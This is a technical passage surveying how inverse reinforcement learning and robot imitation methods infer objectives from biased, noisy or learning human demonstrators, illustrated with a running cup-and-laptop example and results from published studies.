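In a simple version of the construction, an imaginary person chooses a single action between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes their preferences, with values near 0 favouring low actions and values near 1 favouring high ones. This person has θ near 0 but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. Because the interval is so narrow, their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts. But if the one recorded action falls in that interval, the algorithm concludes that θ is near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions.

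Their second theorem rules out such quirks with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive must not become attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

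where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The average is over the situations the person actually visits. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. The condition can fail in ordinary tasks, however. In one three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The cup example behaves much as the theorem suggests, with the reward error roughly proportional to the model error. For the person who chooses less reliably, the KL divergence from the assumed model is 0.22 and the squared error in w is 2.25. For the person whose distance cost has doubled, the figures are 1.01 and 9. This second model error is large, so the laptop is still at risk. The theorem guarantees a small reward error only when the model error is small, and assuming that a tired person is rested may not be a small error.

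Hong and colleagues also applied the theorem to particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but the resulting limits are very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 for the person and 0.98 for the model, the formula allows a KL divergence of up to 500, which rules out almost nothing.

Their experiments are more informative. In three small grid worlds, simulated people could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer square worth less. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were too short-sighted. In a version of the game Lunar Lander, the algorithm had to infer the landing pad's location from the flights of pilots who misjudged the engine or were still learning. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the demonstrator.

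For a test with real people, the researchers collected flights from ten players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the players and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the algorithm's model of the pilot step by step from a near-optimal one towards this policy, the algorithm inferred the pad's position more accurately. This is encouraging, but the algorithm had only one number to infer. The researchers also improved the model by mixing in the same policy that had produced the data, which an engineer couldn't do for a person whose errors were still unknown.

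Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. They also rejected the distance between parameters as a measure of error, because two rewards can have nearly identical parameters and rank all policies in opposite orders if the parameters are close to zero and have opposite signs. Their own measure is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when the rewards are unrelated.

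By this measure, their earlier supposition about the discount factor was wrong in the worst case. However close the assumed discount factor is to the person's own, the algorithm cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The reason is potential shaping. If the person's discount factor is γ₂, adding γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to their reward does not affect what they do. An algorithm that assumes γ₁ can absorb only γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which leaves

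(γ₂ − γ₁)Φ(s′)

as an apparently real reward for reaching s′. With γ₂ − γ₁ = 0.01 and a potential of 1,000 at the left edge of the table, the leftover is 10 for every visit to the edge, twice the penalty for crossing the laptop. The algorithm receives the same behaviour whether or not the person's reward contains the shaping term, so it has to give the same answer in both cases, and that answer cannot be close to both rewards. A slightly wrong model of what actions lead to causes the same kind of trouble.

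Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. Someone who cares very slightly about the laptop and someone who very slightly enjoys endangering it both choose almost at random, so a tiny disturbance can make the algorithm confuse them. This matters because the same mistake can happen with a person who cares a great deal but steers very badly, since the algorithm cannot distinguish a tiny reward from a very low β. If β were 0.05 in the cup example, the person would take the long route 52.5% of the time, and in more than a quarter of sets of 100 trips they would take the short route more often by chance.

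These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to break their guarantee. Few people have a reward with a hidden potential of 1,000 at the edge of a table, and a short list of permitted features would stop the algorithm from inferring one. But such a list would not correct a bias that makes the wrong route more common than the right one. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Hong and colleagues studied the average error in a small family of rewards, while Skalse and Abate studied the worst error among all possible rewards.

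### When a flawed demonstrator reveals more

Human error does not always harm inference. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational people by changing one part of the calculation a perfect planner would make. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated their control over chance, and some were too optimistic. They had to simulate people because nobody knows a real person's reward function with certainty, so they could not have checked the inferred reward against it.

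The researchers tested these people on 20 small random tasks and gave the algorithm the correct model of each bias. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds were, at some strength of the bias, more informative about the reward than a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the results show only that irrationality can help.

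In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in, for example, how much weight they gave to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about the reward from watching them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged normally. Watching this worse driver removed about half of the algorithm's uncertainty about the reward.

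The tired demonstrators in the cup example differ in the same way. Suppose the algorithm knows each person's true β and how costly distance feels to them. With 100 trips from each person, it can estimate w to within about 0.6 for the rested person, about 0.4 for the person whose distance cost has doubled, and about 1.6 for the person who only chooses less reliably. Doubling the distance cost improves the estimate because it brings the two routes closer in value, where a small change in w alters the person's choices the most. This bias therefore gives the best estimate when the algorithm models it correctly, although it did the most damage when the algorithm ignored it.

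*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that when people make yes-or-no decisions with incomplete information, more uncertain decisions make it easier to identify how they weigh a wrong yes against a wrong no. Uncertain decisions can reveal this exact trade-off even when the person decides suboptimally.

All this depends on a suitable model of the error. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm treat biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial guess. But an approximate model often helped a good deal. In many cases it was enough to know the kind of bias without knowing its strength, much as a rough guess at the effort multiplier was enough for the cup. An algorithm that modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed only noise. *From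 Observation to Intervention* questions whether behaviour alone can identify the bias.

People who are still learning a task are a special case because their errors change as they learn. Giles and Chan (2020) illustrate this in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* with a choice between two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana. If the buttons are so unreliable that each gives either fruit half the time, a person who knows this has no reason to favour a button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. But a beginner who gets a banana and presses the same button again probably prefers bananas.

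Giles and Chan then simulated learners in a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards. When choices were fairly noisy (β = 2), learners revealed more about the reward than demonstrators who already knew the task and behaved consistently, but with less noise (β = 10), the experienced demonstrators revealed more. The algorithm had to model the demonstrator as a learner. When it assumed consistent behaviour instead, the probability it assigned to the true reward was barely above the initial 4% after 181 demonstrations.

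The early demonstrations did the most harm because the learner's behaviour was then furthest from the algorithm's assumptions. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. A short warm-up may not be enough for teleoperation, since the operators in the AgiBot trial were far faster after five to seven weeks than at the start. The alternative is to model how the person learns, and here too a rough model helped a lot. In one set of tests, a number between 0 and 1 described how the person learned from the outcome of each attempt. When its true value was 0.5, the algorithm gave the right reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

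These simulated people followed simple learning rules that the algorithm knew in outline, but real operators may not follow such rules. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the same problem with weaker assumptions and aims to infer the reward function itself. Earlier work on assisting a person who is learning assumed that the person was either noisily optimal or a greedy learner, who always picks whatever has worked best so far.

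## Recovering the objective from flawed demonstrations

An engineer who cannot model how a demonstrator goes wrong may still have other useful information, such as which demonstrations are better or who gave each one. Several methods use this information to infer an objective that the demonstrations fall short of. The robot can then practise with this objective as its reward and, if the inference is good, do the task better than the people who taught it.

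### Learning from a ranking

Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, which is the wrong aim when they are poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Someone first ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network then assigns a reward to every state, and a trajectory's total is the sum over its states. For each pair in which trajectory j ranks above trajectory i, the loss is

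−log [exp(total of j) / (exp(total of i) + exp(total of j))].

This is the Boltzmann model with two options, applied to ranking. Minimising the loss trains the network to assign higher total reward to higher-ranked trajectories. If the network has learned what makes some trajectories better than others, its rewards may also be accurate for behaviour better than any of them, and reinforcement learning can then find that behaviour.

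Suppose the person in the cup example watches a recording of each route and ranks the long one higher. The loss for this pair is log(1 + exp(3 − w)), which is about 1.31 at w = 2 and 0.13 at w = 5. The loss keeps falling as w rises, so the ranking implies that w is above 3 but gives no upper limit. The ranking would be the same even if the person had taken the short route on most trips.

T-REX does not need recorded actions, and it does not have to plan while it learns the reward. To get enough training data from a dozen demonstrations, it compares thousands of short excerpts, on the assumption that an excerpt from a better demonstration is usually better.

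In the 2019 tests on eight Atari games, the demonstrations came from software agents at different stages of training, and the researchers ranked the demonstrations by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures are for the best of three training runs. With recordings of novice human players, also ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games.

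Real rankings contain mistakes. Crowd workers who compared videos of the software agents agreed with the true ranking on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using their rankings, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Ranking later demonstrations above earlier ones, because a learning agent's later attempts are usually better, worked about as well as the true ranking on most of the simulated walking tests. A robotics team could do the same with a new operator's first few weeks, but over a long shift the order might have to be reversed if the operator tires.

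A high score is weak evidence that T-REX has found the right objective. In Q\*bert, its learned reward predicted the true score of unfamiliar play poorly, yet the resulting policy scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The policy scored so high because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with close scores.

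### Rankings made from noise

Ranking demonstrations by hand is tedious, and it is difficult when they are all about equally good. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, automated the ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, then runs the cloned policy many times with a fraction of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks runs with less noise higher, and T-REX learns a reward from these artificial rankings. Anything that becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, and anything equally common at every noise level probably doesn't matter.

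D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding more noise makes the policy steadily worse. It also requires running the noisy policies, usually in a simulator, because random actions on a real robot could cause damage.

Brown and colleagues also worked out when a robot with an inferred reward is certain to beat its demonstrator. If the true reward is nearly a weighted sum of known features, a sufficient condition is

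best possible return − demonstrators' average return > e + 2δ/(1 − γ).

Here δ is the largest error in the inferred reward for any state, and e measures how far the robot's feature totals are from those of the best policy. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per state adds 2 units to the gap in return that the condition requires between the demonstrator and the best policy. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is bad, because there is more room for improvement.

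D-REX learned from demonstrations by half-trained agents on nine simulated tasks and beat the best demonstration on eight. The gains were 77% for a hopping robot and 418% for a running one. In Q\*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. It fell short only in Pong, where it lost by 9.5 points on average, although the demonstrator had won by 3.7.

According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), the assumption that performance falls steadily with noise may not hold in more complex tasks. The paper adds that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before the robot starts practising, so the robot can reach situations the demonstrations never covered, where the reward is unreliable.

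### Estimating who is reliable

Datasets often record who gave each demonstration. ILEED, a behavioural cloning method from 2022, uses this information to estimate each person's expertise while it learns a policy, so that the policy imitates people only in situations where they are skilled. It treats every demonstrator as a noisy version of an expert, which does not describe someone who reliably pursues a slightly wrong objective.

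Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the idea to IRL with a method called IRLEED. If the true reward is θ · f, where f is the list of features, demonstrator i acts on the reward (θ + bᵢ) · f. The bias bᵢ describes how their objective departs from the shared one, and each person also has their own rationality parameter βᵢ. The algorithm adjusts all of these to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The gradients resemble those of maximum-entropy IRL:

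for θ: the sum over demonstrators of βᵢ × (observed − predicted feature counts)

for bᵢ: βᵢ × (observed − predicted feature counts of demonstrator i)

Reliable people have more influence on the shared weights. The algorithm raises a person's βᵢ if they earn more than the model predicts, as measured by the reward function estimated for that person.

It is hard to tell how much of a person's behaviour comes from the shared objective and how much from their own bias. Suppose one demonstrator of the cup task is rested and another is so tired that distance feels twice as bad. With β = 1 and a distance penalty of 1, their choices fit w = 5 and w = 2, respectively. A shared w of 5 with biases of 0 and −3 fits the data perfectly, but so does a shared w of 0 with biases of 5 and 2. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many solutions, and they add a penalty for large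 biases in the neural-network version of their method. In the cup example, penalising the squares of the biases would select the average, w = 3.5, and the robot would go around the laptop. With two tired people for each rested one, the average would be 3 and the robot would be indifferent.

In a simulated grid world, policies from IRLEED earned about 30% more reward on average than policies from maximum-entropy IRL, with an especially large advantage when demonstrators were precise but biased. The researchers drew each demonstrator's bias at random around zero, so the demonstrators' errors tended to cancel, which suits a method that behaves like an average. In a simulated lunar landing task with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED, without any practice in the simulator, scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator. ILEED scored 0.84 times as much as the best demonstrator, and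 IRLEED's parent algorithm, which does not distinguish between demonstrators, scored 0.81 times as much. With clean demonstrations, all three did about equally well.

Another test, on the game Space Invaders, combined an expert program's play with recordings of human play that had different colours and frame rates. IRLEED scored 910 with both sets and 768 with the expert's alone, so it benefited somewhat from human recordings that were nearly useless on their own. But Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred rewards only in the grid world, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED's rewards will be closer to the true ones than those of ordinary IRL.

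### Separating the task from the style

People who do a task in different ways can look like people who do it badly. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, tried to deal with both problems at once. Their method, REPRESENT, needs a label saying which style each demonstration follows. It splits the reward for style i into

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ,

where R₀ is the objective that all the styles share, R̃ᵢ is particular to one style, and αᵢ sets how much the style counts.

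For each style, the algorithm learns a first reward and policy with a variant of AIRL. It then adds noise to the policy, as D-REX does, and fits an S-shaped curve to the resulting fall in estimated reward, which smooths out some of the errors in the individual estimates. Finally, it trains all the reward networks together to match these curves. Two other terms in the loss keep the style rewards small and make each one assign lower reward to the other styles' demonstrations.

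The researchers tested REPRESENT on three simulated robots, each with demonstrations in two styles. The shared reward's correlation with the true reward was at least 0.93 on all three. For D-REX, trained on the mixed demonstrations, the correlations were 0.65, 0.78 and −0.39. For the running robot, the demonstrations averaged 1,208 points, the policy trained on the shared reward scored 3,540 and D-REX scored 3,149. For the hopping robot, the corresponding scores were 1,393, 1,692 and 0.9, so D-REX can fail completely when styles are mixed.

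The only human data came from the experimenters, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm and move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. Scores were negative distances from the goal, and the two sets of demonstrations averaged −123 and −174. The policy from the reward shared by both styles scored −106, while policies that kept a particular style scored −122 and −169, hardly better than the demonstrations. The method has not yet been tested on a physical robot, and it requires someone to sort the demonstrations by style first.

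### Stating how bad each demonstrator can be

Kim and colleagues have the engineer give a number for each demonstrator instead of a label. The number is the most by which that person's return could fall short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps only the reward functions under which no demonstrator falls short by more than the stated amount. This extends the feasible reward set to imperfect demonstrators without assuming any particular pattern of mistakes.

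In the cup example, again with a distance penalty of 1, the rested person crosses the laptop on 12% of trips. At the true w of 5, each crossing adds 2 more in penalties than going around, so the person falls short of the best route by an average of 0.24 per trip. If the engineer states a limit of 0.25 on this shortfall, the algorithm keeps values of w from about 2.7 to 5.1. The tired person crosses on 73% of trips and falls short by 1.46. An accurate limit of 1.5 for them allows any w from 0 to about 5.1, which is almost no help. But if the engineer believes the tired person is as good as the rested one and states 0.25 for both, the algorithm keeps only values from about 2.7 to 3.3, which excludes the true value.

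If the limits are true, adding another demonstrator can only shrink the set and never removes the correct rewards. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the remaining set is to the correct one. They measure this by a gap, the most that the truly optimal policy could fall short of the best possible performance under any reward still in the set. A gap of zero means that the truly optimal policy is optimal under every remaining reward.

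The first result is useful when somebody is nearly optimal. If a demonstrator has occupancy d and stated limit ε, and the optimal policy has occupancy d\*, then

gap ≤ ‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε.

The same holds for a weighted average of several demonstrators and their limits, so demonstrators with complementary strengths can together replace a single good demonstrator.

The second result needs nobody who is nearly optimal. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. Suppose that for some correct reward r′ there is a demonstrator k whose actual shortfall is within δ of their stated limit εₖ, and that switching from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal policy's lead over k. The shortfall of k under r̃ is then the sum of three parts:

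- the optimal policy's own shortfall under r̃, which is more than δ
- the increase in its lead over k, which is more than 0
- the shortfall of k under r′, which is at least εₖ − δ

The total is more than εₖ, so demonstrator k's limit rules out r̃. If the dataset has such a demonstrator for every wrong reward, the gap is at most δ, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough. For this to work, the stated limits must be nearly exact as well as true.

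Kim and colleagues also constructed small examples in which other methods stay wrong even though, by the first result, the gap is zero or close to it. In the example for maximum-entropy IRL, one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and many others always take the worse. The method can give the bad demonstrators a low β, but with any β above zero, enough of them will outweigh the good one. They don't affect the feasible-set method, because a limit loose enough to hold for them excludes no reward function.

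The example against ranking has three actions. One demonstrator takes the best action, two take the second-best action nearly every time, and one takes the worst. The ranking puts each of the first three demonstrators above the last but does not compare those three with one another. Most of these comparisons favour the second-best action, so T-REX assigns all the reward to that action. Adding comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones would correct the error. The example shows that an accurate but incomplete ranking can lead T-REX to infer the wrong reward, though it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

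A larger test used grid worlds with 20 portals, squares from which an agent could jump elsewhere. Each simulated demonstrator knew about only one portal. Under the reward that the feasible-set method chose, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method was fitting the combined behaviour of demonstrators who each missed nearly every portal.

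Even a good feasible set contains many rewards, so the algorithm chooses the one under which the demonstrators, on average, beat a known poor policy by the most. This choice matters in the paper's other experiment, where a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer was a chain of calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever another was needed. The trained model preferred the correct answer to an answer with at most one error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

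Part of that difference may come from the poor policy used for comparison, which wrote the placeholder for every tool. That policy gave the feasible-set method direct evidence that the placeholder was a mistake, while maximum-entropy IRL had only the demonstrations, where the placeholder was common.

In both experiments the researchers set every demonstrator's limit to 0.1. An engineer with real operators would have to specify how far each one falls short of an unwritten objective. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest starting with loose limits, then tightening them while checking the robot's performance on validation data. That is reasonable for a factory task with a measurable output. It is much harder when the robot has to learn how much someone cares about their laptop, because you would already need to know that to check the robot's performance.

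### Beating the demonstrator on every count

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, do not assume that demonstrators are trying to do their best. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions often settle for something good enough. A novice at a lunar landing game, for example, may be happy with a slow, jerky landing as long as nothing crashes. This standard can change from one demonstration to the next as the person gains skill or gets tired.

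The method needs a list of cost features, such as distance and crossings, of which everyone would want less. If the robot does at least as well as a demonstration on every feature, the demonstrator should accept the result regardless of how they weighed the features that day. Training reduces a quantity called subdominance, which adds up, for each feature k,

max(0, αₖ × (robot's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1).

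The subdominance term for feature k reaches zero only when the robot beats the demonstration on that feature by a margin of 1/αₖ. A poor demonstration that the robot already beats by this margin on every feature has no further influence, so nobody has to identify and remove it. The robot learns by minimising subdominance directly, without inferring a single reward function.

Shah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the robot's behaviour will on average be unacceptable for at most the same share of new demonstrations as the share of training demonstrations it fails to beat by the margin on at least one feature. If it fails on 30 out of 100 training demonstrations, its behaviour will on average be acceptable for at least 70% of new ones. The new demonstrations must come from the same mix as the training data, so the result covers changing standards only if that data includes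 people in similar states. None of the experiments varied fatigue.

On five simulated tasks, the main version of the method matched or beat a demonstration on every feature more often than another randomly chosen demonstration did, by a factor of 1.03 to 2.64. T-REX almost never did so, because it often improved some features while worsening others. For instance, it learned to balance a pole on a cart but moved the cart sideways far more than the demonstrators had. However, this measure favours a method trained to satisfy it, and a version of T-REX that used the same features got the highest true score on the hopping task.

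The researchers also recorded non-expert players landing the spacecraft with a game controller. Their landings averaged 173 points. The main version of the new method averaged 193, compared with −75 for behavioural cloning and −569 for T-REX. But four other versions of the new method scored between −487 and 6, so the evidence of success with human data comes from only one version and three training runs.

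### Learning from failures

An operator who demonstrates pouring coffee and deletes every attempt that ends in a spill is discarding data that a learning algorithm could use. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) adapts maximum causal entropy IRL to learn from both failed and successful demonstrations. The method requires someone to label each demonstration as a success or a failure.

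The policy must still match the average feature counts of the successes. The failures add a second set of weights to the reward, which for each feature is

(policy's count − failures' count) / λ.

If λ is 1 and the current policy crosses the laptop on 12% of trips while every failed demonstration crosses it, the failures lower the reward for a crossing by 0.88. The algorithm starts with a large λ, which gives the failures little influence, and gradually lowers it. Where failures resemble successes, the added weight stays small, so the robot can still learn from a failure that was mostly right.

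In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle, this method learned a clear penalty around the obstacle. Ordinary IRL learned a flat reward there because the successful demonstrations rarely went near the obstacle. The new method still outperformed ordinary IRL when the researchers greatly increased the number of successful demonstrations and included only a few failed ones.

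Shiarlis and colleagues also used 47 recordings of an expert driving a telepresence robot politely around a person, and 59 failures that they made by driving rudely in a simulator. Failures like these are safe and easy to produce on purpose. Nobody knew the true reward for polite driving, so they inferred one reward from the successes and another from the failures, then tested whether their method could learn from new data generated using those two rewards. It did better than ordinary IRL, but they never ran the learned policy on the real robot.

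### When every demonstrator makes the same mistake

Suppose everyone who demonstrates the cup task is so tired that they mind distance twice as much as usual. Ordinary IRL would then infer w = 2.

IRLEED would reach the same answer. Everyone's choices fit w = 2, so a shared value of 2 with no individual biases explains the data perfectly and incurs no penalty. REPRESENT has a similar weakness, because it keeps the style rewards small, which moves anything the styles have in common into the shared objective. Both methods rely on differences between people to find errors, and there are no differences in this example.

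D-REX would do even worse. If the added noise sometimes chooses the route by a coin flip, the noisiest runs cross the laptop half the time and the cleanest ones 73% of the time. D-REX ranks the cleanest runs highest, so it learns to favour crossing. By the standard the person holds when rested, the coin flip is better, with an average return of −7 against about −7.5, so the assumption that demonstrations beat random behaviour fails.

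With a valid limit of 1.5, the feasible-set method keeps every w from 0 to about 5.1, including the correct value. But if the comparison policy chooses routes by a coin flip, the algorithm selects w = 0, because that value gives the tired demonstrators their largest advantage over the comparison policy. Kim and colleagues require a comparison policy that is substantially worse than the demonstrators, and the coin flip is not. With a policy that always crosses the laptop, the algorithm would select a w of about 5.1, but an engineer would choose that policy only if they already knew that crossing was the mistake. Stricter limits cannot solve this, because a reward that makes everyone's behaviour optimal satisfies any limit.

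Focused satisficing can correct some shared errors. If every operator's hand wobbles, the robot can take a shorter path than all of them and do better on every feature. The method cannot determine which of the two routes is better, because one is longer and the other has more crossings.

Labels and rankings can reveal the mistake if the person supplying them judges by a different standard from the one in the recordings. Most trips over a laptop end without a spill, so a supervisor who looks only at the outcome will label them successes. The method of Shiarlis and colleagues will then match the 73% crossing rate among those successes. If the supervisor counts every crossing as a failure, the remaining successes all go around the laptop, and simple imitation would be enough. With T-REX, a rested person who ranks the long route higher pushes w above 3, no matter how rarely that route appears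 in the data. If the same person ranks the routes at the end of a shift, and distance still feels twice as bad, they will rank the short route higher.

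## How robot developers go beyond raw demonstrations

Developers of working robots coach operators to record better demonstrations, remove recordings that make the policy worse, take over when the robot goes wrong, and let it practise. They rarely try to infer the demonstrator's reward function, but all four methods still require some standard for telling good behaviour from bad, such as a measure of smooth movement, a success label or an operator's decision to take control. That standard usually covers only part of what the person cares about.

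### Coaching the operator

*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, a study from Siemens, tested a system that reviews each demonstration as soon as it ends. A vision-language model examines camera images spaced 2.5 seconds apart and estimates which step of the task the robot has reached. Other software checks the robot's movement data for jerky motion, long pauses, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and commands near the limits of their range. Expert demonstrations set the thresholds for these faults. A language model then turns the results into advice, such as holding an object by its edge so the robot's other hand has room to take it.

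In a test on 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of the 28 that an expert had judged to be failures and wrongly flagged 2 of the 72 successes. It took 43 seconds per recording, or 20 if it started during the demonstration, while the expert took 15. Three novices then steered a humanoid robot to pass an object from hand to hand. The one who received feedback succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, and the two without it succeeded in 67% and 53%. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to talent. Success also meant making no more than three errors, apparently as counted by the same system that gave the feedback. The researchers did not train a policy on the recordings.

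A demonstration that is good overall can still have a bad stretch, so *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) scores every moment of a demonstration separately. Its algorithm fits a statistical model to the position of the robot's hand, its progress through the task and the local score. To generate a movement, the algorithm picks the position at each point in the task that the model associates with an unusually high score. The resulting movement follows whichever demonstration was best at that point. Where all of them were poor, the algorithm draws a straight line between the nearest good positions.

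The robot then carries out this movement, slowing down and lighting a red lamp where it lacks good data. The person can push the arm onto a better path, and the corrected run becomes a new demonstration. Eight people used the method to teach an arm to trace a copper pipe with a probe, with each loss of contact counted as a penalty. They reported less physical effort than when they guided the arm through the whole task. In a separate comparison on the same pipe, the method performed up to 27% better on average with the scores than without them.

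The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on a simulated driving task in which the car left the road at some point in all 15 human demonstrations. The system needed an average of 430 further attempts to learn to stay on the road. That many attempts could be slow or dangerous on a real robot, which is a good reason to ask a person for help with the difficult parts.

### Removing demonstrations that make the policy worse

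As the experiments with mixed operators showed, a successful demonstration can still harm a policy. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate that harm directly. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it, and give each run a return R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. An influence function then estimates how the probability of each action in those runs would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. This avoids retraining the policy for every demonstration. Ignoring a constant, a demonstration's score is

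average over runs of (R × the demonstration's total influence on the run's actions).

A demonstration scores high if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. An engineer can then delete the lowest-scoring demonstrations.

In one test, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The robot slid the bin into place in two thirds of the demonstrations, and picked it up and moved it first in the rest. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the demonstrations it selected succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. A method that favours consistent demonstrations did not fix the problem, because the sliding demonstrations were more consistent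 than the others.

Demo-SCORE, the method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025), takes a simpler approach. It trains classifiers to distinguish the states in successful runs from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations whose states most resemble those in successful runs. It needs both kinds of run, so it could not help with the bin.

It can also misidentify the cause of a failure. In another test by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The policy had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally, so it often let the upper book fall. Demo-SCORE apparently attributed the failures to the stacked book. CUPID identified the misleading correlation between background and movement, and success rose from 44% to 84%. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts,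 but the improvement is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Filtering does not always help. In a simulated block-lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance, but in the square nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

### Taking over while the robot works

Operators can also correct the policy in situations where it fails. In this practical form of DAgger, the person takes control instead of labelling every state. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built leader arms that move along with the robot while the policy is in charge. The operator takes control by touching a grip, and the policy resumes when they let go. After every 25 attempts, the researchers retrained the policy on the original demonstrations and all the corrections so far.

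They tested this on eight tasks, including making popcorn and packing books into a box. The initial policies averaged a 25.6% success rate. Adding 100 full demonstrations per task raised the average to 58.3%, while adding 100 attempts with corrections, spread over four rounds, raised it to 93.9%. Operators spent 72% less time in control per attempt in the last round than in the first.

The researchers trained only on the moments when the operator was in control, because the robot's own actions may have made a takeover necessary. In a simulated task with strawberries, including all the robot's actions as though they were good demonstrations gave a success rate of 11%, compared with 93% for the operator's corrections alone. But in a fridge-opening task, the two approaches reached 88% and 90%, so training on the robot's uncorrected actions is not always harmful.

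Three operators with different amounts of experience also taught a robot to hang up a mug, in three rounds of 25 attempts. They were in control for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time in the first round, and 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7% over all three. If the rounds took equally long, each operator was in control for about 10% to 14% of the last two, so most of the difference between operators disappeared. But these figures measure how much people intervened, and an operator who becomes more tolerant of mistakes will also intervene less.

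### Practising after imitation

Imitation doesn't reward a robot for working faster than its demonstrators, and corrections mostly address large mistakes. Reinforcement learning can reward speed directly. The robot company Humanoid goes further in *KinetIQ Ascend*, arguing that a model that copies demonstrations "cannot exceed the demonstrator's speed or quality". This is too strong, since LOPAL can combine the best parts of several demonstrations.

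Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, does this with a method called RECAP. The company first trains a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then adapts it to one task with further demonstrations. The robot attempts the task, an expert may take over when it errs, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. These labels determine the reward at each step:

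- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- −C at the end of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total future reward from the camera images, the robot's state and the instruction. In a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. RECAP uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each action, which measures whether things went better than expected:

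advantage = reward over the next N steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before.

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain. If it predicts 80 after 10 more steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the arm hesitates and the network predicts 95 instead, the advantage is −10 − 95 + 100 = −5.

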